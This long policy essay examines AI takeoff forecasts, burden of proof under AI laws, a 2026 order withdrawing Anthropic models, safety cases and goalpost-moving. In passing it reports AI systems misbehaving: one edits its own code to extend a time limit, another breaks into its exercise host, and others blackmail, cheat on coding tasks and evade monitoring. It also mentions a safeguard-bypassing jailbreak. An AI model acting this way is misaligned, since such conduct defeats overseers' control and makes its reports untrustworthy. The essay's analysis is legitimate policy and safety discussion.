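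One could also count extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and give it a 1% chance, but that figure depends on how the outcomes are divided. Finally, one could treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger exists. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies showing that the new coronavirus spread between people, and reassured the public on that basis.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. But Cowen's essay relies less on inferring safety from ignorance than Alexander suggests. Its other claims, that AI's benefits are immense and that standing still isn't an option, are about the downsides of holding AI back. Someone could accept them and still think disaster fairly likely.

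Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, which is to give a statement a 50% probability if he knows nothing about it, is also unreliable. "AI kills everyone," "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't all have a 50% chance, and dividing the possibilities differently gives different answers, which was his objection to the 1% figure. He reached his estimate of a 33% chance that AI would cause extinction by thinking about the question, not by applying such a rule.

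Another reply to Cowen is a thought experiment set ten million years ago. Suppose someone had asked then for a model, tested against data, showing that the descendants of African apes might threaten the descendants of ground sloths, the huge plant-eaters of the Americas. The two groups lived on different continents, a sloth would have won any fight, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who foresaw the danger would have had to speculate about apes inventing weapons. Yet humans, who descended from those apes, reached the Americas and probably helped drive the giant sloths to extinction.

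So a danger can be real even if no data-tested model could have revealed it. But the example doesn't help anyone recognise such a danger, because an equally imaginative observer could have told the same story about parrots or octopuses and been wrong. The example also fits AI less well now than in 2023, because developers can measure how much AI contributes to research, while an observer of the apes would have had nothing comparable to measure.

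Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to make the case for concern without relying on a particular scenario. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons. False alarms during the Cold War nearly set off a nuclear war, and nobody needed to predict exactly how an accident would happen to want reliable control of the weapons. By the same reasoning, the lack of a convincing way to control AI more capable than people is already a serious problem. Aschenbrenner added that Cowen had once been just as agnostic about the pace of AI progress and had been wrong, while many who predicted that progress were now worried about control.

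The track record is only modest evidence, since someone can foresee how capable AI will become and still misjudge how dangerous it will be. The comparison with weapons is more useful, but it also depends on a forecast. Aschenbrenner assumes that advanced AI could do the work of 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, and a reader who doubts this could reasonably ask for a model of how AI would reach that level.

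But his proposals didn't depend heavily on the forecast. He wanted billion-dollar research programmes on controlling AI, and independent audits before developers released powerful models. He opposed a six-month pause in 2023 because it would achieve little, but could imagine supporting one if auditors found credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe. He asked for much stronger evidence for a pause, which would be more disruptive, than for research or audits.

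### A forecast of no takeoff needs a model too

Cowen makes forecasts of his own. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he argued in a keynote that "human bottlenecks" would keep AI from raising economic growth by more than about half a percentage point, from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. In an earlier interview with Patel, he relied on interest rates and share prices, which looked "startlingly normal," and on experts such as Jones, who wasn't predicting very rapid growth. Patel answered that the main input to Jones's model is population, so if AI effectively multiplies the number of people, the same model predicts explosive growth.

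The bottlenecks may well be real, but a model would have to show how severe they are and whether AI could remove them. Progress inside AI companies could also be very fast, at least for a time, while the wider economy grows slowly.

People who expect AI progress to level off often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) accepts this but gives examples of forecasters who expected the flattening too soon. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to steady, and energy forecasters that solar growth was about to slow. Early in 2026, a Wharton team predicted that METR's time horizons would flatten, but the next model released didn't fit the prediction. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) argues that nobody has a compelling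 reason to place the limit of AI progress at any particular level, including just below human ability.

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will last, on average, about as long again as it has lasted already. METR's trend starts in 2019, so the rule would extend it to about 2033. But the rule gives no reason to expect the pace to rise, as it would in a takeoff, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. Anyone who forecasts a plateau, a steady trend or a takeoff should be able to explain why.

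Cowen's latest test, published in August in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), involves no equations. He challenges worriers to buy put options, which let the owner sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options, and suspects that people who refuse don't really expect things to turn out so badly.

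Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people who fear an AI catastrophe also expect AI to transform the economy, so most of the investment advice he has heard from them is to bet on rising prices, including one tip that paid off, "Buy Nvidia". Cowen had already argued that most disasters would have frightening early stages, during which put options would pay out well before everyone died.

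Someone who sincerely worries about an AI catastrophe could still decline to buy puts. Suppose that $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in a crash, so they break even if a crash has a 5% chance. A worrier might give catastrophe a 10% chance that year but expect only a quarter of catastrophes to begin with a crash early enough to collect the money. That gives a 2.5% chance of a payout from catastrophe, so the puts are worth buying only if ordinary crashes add at least another 2.5%. In any case, the test concerns what worriers believe, and a regulator needs to know whether they are right.

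### When the model itself may be wrong

A model that produces a precise number may still contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for unlikely catastrophes. One of their examples is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, a risk that physicists had argued was negligible. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

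P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk estimate usually covers only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possible flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the model's estimate. The total risk is about 11 in a million. If the modellers refined their estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 9%. If they halved the chance of a flaw, it would fall by about 45%.

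A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers had predicted. The designers understood nuclear physics well, but they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

Takeoff models are much more likely to be flawed than that. Suppose a government starts with a 15% probability of a takeoff, gives a new model a 30% chance of being sound, and will return to 15% if the model is unsound. A model that puts the probability at 1% should lower the government's estimate only to 10.8% (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 15%). A model that puts it at 90% should raise the estimate to 37.5%.

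The formula therefore weakens an alarming model as well as a reassuring one. It also means that a model can't replace judgment, because the government needed judgment both to arrive at the 15% and to decide how far to trust the model.

### When a government may insist on a model

A government can reasonably insist on a credible takeoff model before acting if it can get one in time, if the result could change its decision, and if it demands the same of people who want to go ahead.

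Whether a takeoff model can be ready in time depends on what evidence the government requires. Covid modellers received new case numbers every day, and climate modellers had long temperature records. No AI takeoff has happened before, so a government that insists on testing every step of a model against data will have to wait for the event it wants to anticipate.

A model's result may change some decisions and not others. With the invented costs used earlier to compare policies, a reporting duty breaks even at a probability of about 5%, security and outside testing at about 8%, and a halt at 20%. If the result would leave a government at either 10.8% or 37.5%, it should adopt the first two regardless, and only the halt depends on the model. But a government that began at 5% would end at 3.8% or 30.5%, so the model could affect all three decisions.

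The demand for a credible takeoff model must also apply to both sides, or it puts the burden of proof on one of them. If a government wants stronger evidence from one side because that side's mistake would have worse consequences, it should defend this as a judgment about consequences instead of presenting it as a scientific standard.

A government doesn't need a takeoff model before it imposes a reporting duty. Modellers lack the data they need to build a good one, and the reports would supply it.

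Cowen himself seems willing to support inexpensive preparation under uncertainty. In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement warning that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years. More than 200 economists and others, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it came out, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes it as a call for urgent preparation. Fortune (2026) reports that Korinek, one of its organisers, described economists as "driving in the fog." The signatories didn't wait for an agreed model, though preparing for AI's economic effects is a much smaller step than slowing its development.

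An explicit argument with probabilities should be enough to justify stronger security. It would cover who might steal a model, how likely they are to succeed and what they could do with it. Theft could be dangerous even if AI progress stayed steady, because a stolen model might help with hacking or weapons.

The argument can be short, but it needs numbers that bear on the decision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes an "ultra-minimal" case for worrying about AI safety, which includes at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. At the invented costs, 1% would be too low to justify any of the three measures, so anyone using this argument for security would have to defend a higher probability or a larger benefit. A takeoff model becomes more useful when a government considers protection against the most capable states, which is expensive and could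 slow research.

Cowen's demand for a model is most reasonable for an international halt, because the costs are high and the decision could easily depend on the model's result. Supporters of a halt should publish a mechanism with equations, show how the conclusion changes across plausible inputs, compare the early steps with the data so far, and let critics examine all of it.

They also need a model of the halt itself, because whether countries would comply can matter as much as whether a takeoff is coming. In the invented example, a halt costs 50 and prevents a harm of 250. If the halt worked only when every country complied, and the chance of that were 50%, it would prevent 125 on average. The break-even probability would then rise from 20% to 40%, so even the alarming model's 37.5% would be slightly too low to justify a halt.

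Opponents of a halt have to meet the same standard. Cowen's March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* warns that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI, according to the summary in The Free Press. In a later column for The Free Press, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance. Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that disarmament is unstable when a technology is improving quickly, because a country that cheats can soon overtake the rest. These claims are plausible, but they are forecasts of what governments and companies will do, so opponents should state how likely they think cheating is, how soon other countries would detect it, and how far ahead the cheating country could get before then.

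A government that requires a test of the last step before a takeoff in effect rules out a halt, however strong the other evidence becomes. Negotiating the terms of a halt and developing ways to detect cheating would be far less burdensome than halting, so governments could start both while the modelling continues.

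## Who has to prove what under AI laws and proposals?

Legislators can decide who bears the burden of proof without settling whether an AI takeoff is coming. They have assigned that burden for drugs, fuel and chemicals, sometimes requiring a company to show its product is safe and sometimes requiring a regulator to show it is dangerous.

### How the law treats other hazards

Drug makers carry the heaviest burden of proof, and inconclusive evidence keeps a new drug off the market. Under the American statute on new drugs, published on govinfo, regulators must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe." The maker must also prove that the drug works, normally with well-controlled trials. The Food and Drug Administration's rule *Refusal to approve an application* (2012) makes insufficient information about safety a reason for refusal in its own right.

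In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law covering additives that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The court reasoned that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so a lower probability can justify action when the potential harm is greater, much as in the break-even formula. It also accepted "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" in place of one decisive study.

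In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The workplace safety agency had presumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise. The court held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. Three of the nine justices added that the agency had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". The risk itself could be small, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might count as significant. The agency did not need scientific certainty and could err on the side of protection.

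The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows governments to act once they have identified a potential danger, even if scientists are still uncertain about the risk. The measures should be proportionate and open to review as the science improves. Requiring approval before sale shifts the burden of proof to producers, but the Commission warned that this "cannot be made a general rule." According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

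These precedents support different standards of proof for different measures. The judges in the lead case noted that another part of the same law required proof of actual harm, but only before much more disruptive controls. In the benzene case, the three justices suggested that the agency could require monitoring and medical tests even below its exposure limit, to check whether the limit was low enough. That is a good precedent for requiring reports on automated research before there is enough evidence to justify a halt.

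An American AI law would need to state its standard clearly because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. In the case about lead in gasoline, the court had given great deference to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". Drug approval is also an imperfect model because it controls sales, and AI that speeds up research could be dangerous inside the company that built it before it goes on sale.

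### What AI laws require

Existing AI laws mostly require developers to produce information, and usually let them decide whether to release a model. The European Union's AI Act has the strongest rules, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with them. The rules are lighter in California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, and in New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

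| Law | Main trigger | Evidence owed | Recipient | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Tests, a risk assessment and an account of the safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | The developer allows a safety margin, and the Commission can investigate |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, by a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public, and a state emergency office for risks from internal use | The developer follows its own framework |
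| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | A safety framework and prompt reports of safety incidents | The public and a new state oversight office | The developer follows its own framework |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the extra duties apply unless its argument is convincing. For a smaller model, the Commission must make the case for imposing those duties.

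Those duties include testing the model, reducing its risks, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents. A company that signs the Code promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing for uncertainty. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Each company sets its own risk levels and margin for uncertainty, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same ambiguous test result. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its recall.

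SB 53 comes closer to the problem of automated research in one respect. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models they have not released to the public. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company could double its pace of research and have nothing to report under this provision if it saw no material risk of such an incident.

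Under SB 53, a company can release a model even if it can't show that the model is safe. The company must publish its framework, follow it and describe the model's risks honestly. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum fine for these models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

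New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated was closer to California's law. It dropped the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so the state rules may not last.

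### Computing power as a trigger

Computing power is a convenient trigger because it is easy to forecast and a regulator can check it against records of chips and cloud services. A computing threshold also exempts most small companies, since few can afford training runs large enough to reach it.

But a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then about two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could train an equally capable one with 10^25. The new model would fall below California's threshold. A developer can also improve an existing model with better tools and prompts, or let it work longer on each problem, without a large new training run.

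The trigger in these laws measures the wrong activity for a takeoff. It counts the operations used to train a model, but the feedback loop depends on how much computing power a company uses for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. The largest training runs had already passed both legal thresholds by 2025, so a regulator can no longer infer from a crossing that something has changed. A second trigger could cover the share of research that AI performs or a sharp rise in the pace of progress. Both are harder to measure than training operations, but a company could report them without anyone having to prove that they were dangerous.

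### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security. He had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order created a voluntary framework for the government to examine a model for up to 30 days, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains. It expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models.

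According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies were to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model" under the framework. A model that excelled at AI research but was unremarkable at hacking could therefore fall outside it. This narrow focus fits the order's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

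Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter on the evening of 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

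The government hasn't published the evidence behind the order, and the two sides described it differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

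Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If this argument about marginal risk was right, withdrawing Anthropic's models averted very little harm, because an attacker could use a competitor's. A rapid withdrawal may have been sensible if Sacks was right. An outsider would need to see the jailbreak and compare the results with those of other models to tell who was right.

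The legal procedure didn't require the government to publish such a comparison. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its power to require an export licence by letter, without a public rulemaking. Just Security notes that the government doesn't publish these letters, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes export rules as an awkward fit for access to a model. Foreign users of an online service never receive the model itself, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything to them.

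The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July. A short, reversible measure needs less evidence than a permanent one, so the government could perhaps have defended a brief suspension while it investigated. But it set no end date and never said what evidence would persuade it to lift the order.

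The episode also affected companies that had received no order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. R Street, a free-market think tank, called the June directive the preclearance system that the executive order had ruled out.

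The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it. Developers may know more, but the public can't tell whether the government has to show that a model is dangerous or the company has to show that it is safe, or what happens if neither can.

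### Proposals to put the burden on developers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would remain in place as long as the evidence was inconclusive.

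How strict this standard is depends on what scientists would have to agree about. Suppose they would have to agree that the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Keeping the ban whenever the chance is higher makes sense only if the loss it averts (M) is at least 19 times the loss it causes (C). Many signatories would say that human extinction easily meets that test. But C would grow the longer the ban lasted, and M would shrink if some countries ignored it.

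A consensus is also hard to recognise, because someone has to decide whose opinion counts and many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want to proceed. The statement doesn't specify when ordinary AI development becomes superintelligence development, so a government that adopted it would still need a threshold.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with one of several listed precursor traits. The government would have to prove only that a system had a forbidden trait, not that it was close to superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

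The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That is a serious problem for a list of precursors. If a trait appears in every dangerous system but also in half of the harmless ones, finding it raises a 10% probability of danger to only 18%. Given the costs used earlier, 18% would be too low to justify a halt but high enough to justify security and outside testing. Supporters can fairly reply that a precursor must appear early to be useful. They could also test each trait on existing models before writing it into law, and drop any that don't distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

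A narrower approach would regulate recursive self-improvement directly. In November, Casar called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress. Such a rule would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, since AI already writes much of the code that developers use to build new models. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks how to make that distinction and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

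Looking at how a model is configured seems more promising than relying on a single capability score. The same model might be fairly safe when it suggests code for engineers to review, and much less safe when it can train, test and deploy its successor without anyone's approval. An inspector could check these permissions directly, even without knowing how capable the model was. But a company could speed up its research dramatically while people still approved every step, so permissions alone won't reveal a takeoff.

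### How a safety case works

A developer that bears the burden of proof can present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many industries use safety cases, which spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. In the nuclear industry, a company may need a regulator to approve its safety case before it can build or operate a plant.

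*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a developer might submit for a model that anyone can use online. The main claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To support it, the developer would argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tried. The developer would break this argument down into specific dangerous abilities and argue that the model lacks each one.

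The evidence includes test results, reports from outside attackers, and forecasts of how much the model could improve after release with better tools. The developer must also state the conditions under which its case holds, such as who can use the model and how much the model may improve before the case expires. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

This is an inability argument, like those Painter described, and it has to be extremely reliable to support such a strong claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and that a model with that ability has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing the event. The possible error alone adds an annual risk of one in 100,000, or 100 times the target.

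The argument becomes even weaker as models improve and testers run out of tasks that the models fail. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer could instead argue that its safeguards would prevent harm, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause it.

Both are harder to support, especially for automated research. Programs that block dangerous requests from the public don't help much when the user is the developer. The developer would have to show that it can limit what its automated researchers do and detect sabotage in their work. If it relies on the model's good behaviour, it must explain why the model would keep behaving well outside tests.

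A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Safety cases therefore need an independent reviewer with the time and skill to find mistakes.

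### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

The main objection to making developers prove safety is that they may be unable to. Nobody can test everything a general-purpose system might do, and the most important evidence about a takeoff may not exist until it begins. The requirement could then amount to a permanent ban. Buhl and colleagues partly concede this, writing that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

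The usual reply is that the law rarely demands proof of perfect safety. Drug makers don't have to show that a medicine will never hurt anyone, and a safety case has to show only that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The standard can also depend on the decision. With the hypothetical losses used earlier, a halt is worthwhile only if the probability of a takeoff is above 20%. A developer trying to avoid a halt would therefore have to show that the probability was below 20%, which may be difficult but doesn't require certainty.

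Drug makers can also build up evidence in stages, starting with a few volunteers. AI developers can similarly give a system more computing power and fewer restrictions as it passes each test. These tests are less reassuring than drug trials because a model that behaves well in a small trial may behave differently once it can affect its own training.

If developers can't provide enough evidence, moving the burden to the regulator won't solve the problem. The regulator would have even less information, and the system would go ahead because nobody could prove that it was dangerous. It seems better to decide whether allowing a dangerous system or blocking a safe one would be the worse mistake, and assign the burden accordingly. A legislature that requires proof of safety should specify what evidence would be enough, and if it can't think of any, it should defend the requirement as a ban.

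### Who may see the private evidence

Whoever bears the burden of proof, someone outside the company has to be able to check the evidence. The FDA can refuse a drug application if the maker won't let officials inspect its facilities and relevant records, or if the application leaves out a study without explaining why. A drug company therefore can't submit its favourable trials and keep the others private. Anthropic, by contrast, could decide which parts of METR's assessment the public saw.

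The EU's Act gives the Commission comparable powers over the largest AI models, including the power to access and evaluate them. SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the nature of the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full versions for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an independent audit, so the state depends heavily on the company's own account and on employees' reports.

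A mandatory audit would address this weakness if the auditor could choose what to examine and report its conclusions without the company's permission. The company could still ask a regulator to keep technical details confidential. To assess automated research, auditors would need to see internal test scores, the allocation of computing power, and records of what AI agents had done. They should also repeat the audit regularly to keep their findings current.

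Trade secrets needn't prevent AI audits. American drug law already lets a competitor examine a confidential application to check for patent infringement. The competitor may use the information only for that purpose, under restrictions like those a court would impose. AI auditors could work under similar terms, with penalties for leaks.

Congress can also demand evidence without passing a new law, as in the proposal to subpoena METR's full assessment. A subpoena is useful for one urgent question, but getting one depends on which party controls a committee and whether its members are interested. A regulator with a standing right to the data could follow changes from one model to the next.

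Access to the government's own evidence is just as important if officials can withdraw a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a related proposal days before the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

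Some evidence about cyber weapons has to stay secret, but a judge could examine it privately and hear from independent experts. There is much less reason to hide the rules for deciding whether an AI model can be released. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to obtain the Trump administration's framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

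## When is it fair to change the criteria in a dispute about AI risk?

A statute can specify in advance what evidence will count, but most arguments about AI risk have no such rule. People on every side have changed their criteria after seeing a result. Sometimes they had learned something and sometimes they were avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, and an outsider can't always tell which.

### Who has moved the goalposts

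AI sceptics have been changing the criteria the longest. People treat a task as a mark of intelligence until a machine can do it, then decide that it never required intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the summary "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter also predicted in the book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

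Signs of danger can stop alarming people in the same way. Scott Alexander's September 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* discussed two recent incidents. An AI system that wrote scientific papers had tried to edit its own code to extend its time limit. An OpenAI model, given a hacking exercise with a broken target, had broken into the system hosting the exercise and got the answer from there. Alexander thought people would once have seen such behaviour as a clear warning, but each incident had a dull explanation and few people worried. He expected the same reaction to later warning signs.

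People who warn of catastrophe have revised their claims too. Yudkowsky once asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could improve itself so fast that it left human society behind. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, points out that modern AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, so anyone who feared that scenario should now be less afraid. Gyges sees no sign that they are, and infers that "the goalposts will always move." That inference is too strong, because someone could worry less about a basement project but more about the unexpectedly fast progress of large companies, and end up about as worried as before. But they should be able to explain both changes.

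Anthropic's changes to its research threshold are one of many cases of developers rewriting their safety policies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that about 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to just under half.

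The companies' explanations are a bigger problem. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, they could not, although in about half of those cases the account mentioned the general area. Companies left out weakenings (70%) more often than strengthenings (52%). Language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

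One of these changes was to Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research, which in 2025 referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." A later version says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates," though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened." METR found an acceleration of 1.9x at Anthropic, which would have come very close to the old example, but it is hard to say whether it would count under the new wording.

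### Can anyone test the case for doom?

The most detailed recent charge of evasion is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that today's training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

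Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable." They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models that would be easy to make friendly, then insisting that such models had been compatible with their theory all along.

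Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book, which lists misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and all recognisably human, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

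Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a model's friendliness weak evidence, because developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

The request for testable predictions is fair, but these two replies are weaker. We dismiss the poisoning theory because we have long experience of colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of AI more capable than people. The theory of human drives is also hard to test, because language models learn from human writing and almost anything they do will resemble something people have done. Barnett and colleagues don't describe what an alien misdeed would look like.

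Readers raised other objections when the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting it has to rest partly on logical argument. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

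A claim about a one-time event can also be true even if nobody can test it beforehand. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists considered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't try this on a small scale, but they could calculate that such a fire would die out, based on known nuclear reactions and rates of heat loss that could be tested before the explosion.

It is reasonable to ask the same of Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers can study whether training tends to leave models with unintended goals, whether this gets better or worse as models become more capable, and whether models behave differently when they detect no monitoring. If unintended goals became steadily rarer in more capable models, even when the models could not detect monitoring, the book's argument would be much weaker.

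Whether society gets only one attempt to make AI safe depends partly on how fast AI takes off. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft today, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that period, people could find problems and fix them, as developers have done since the first GPT models. But if it lasted only a few months, they might have little time to fix anything.

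### Evidence that can only point one way

A simple rule of probability catches one kind of evasion. Let H be the claim in dispute and E a possible result. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

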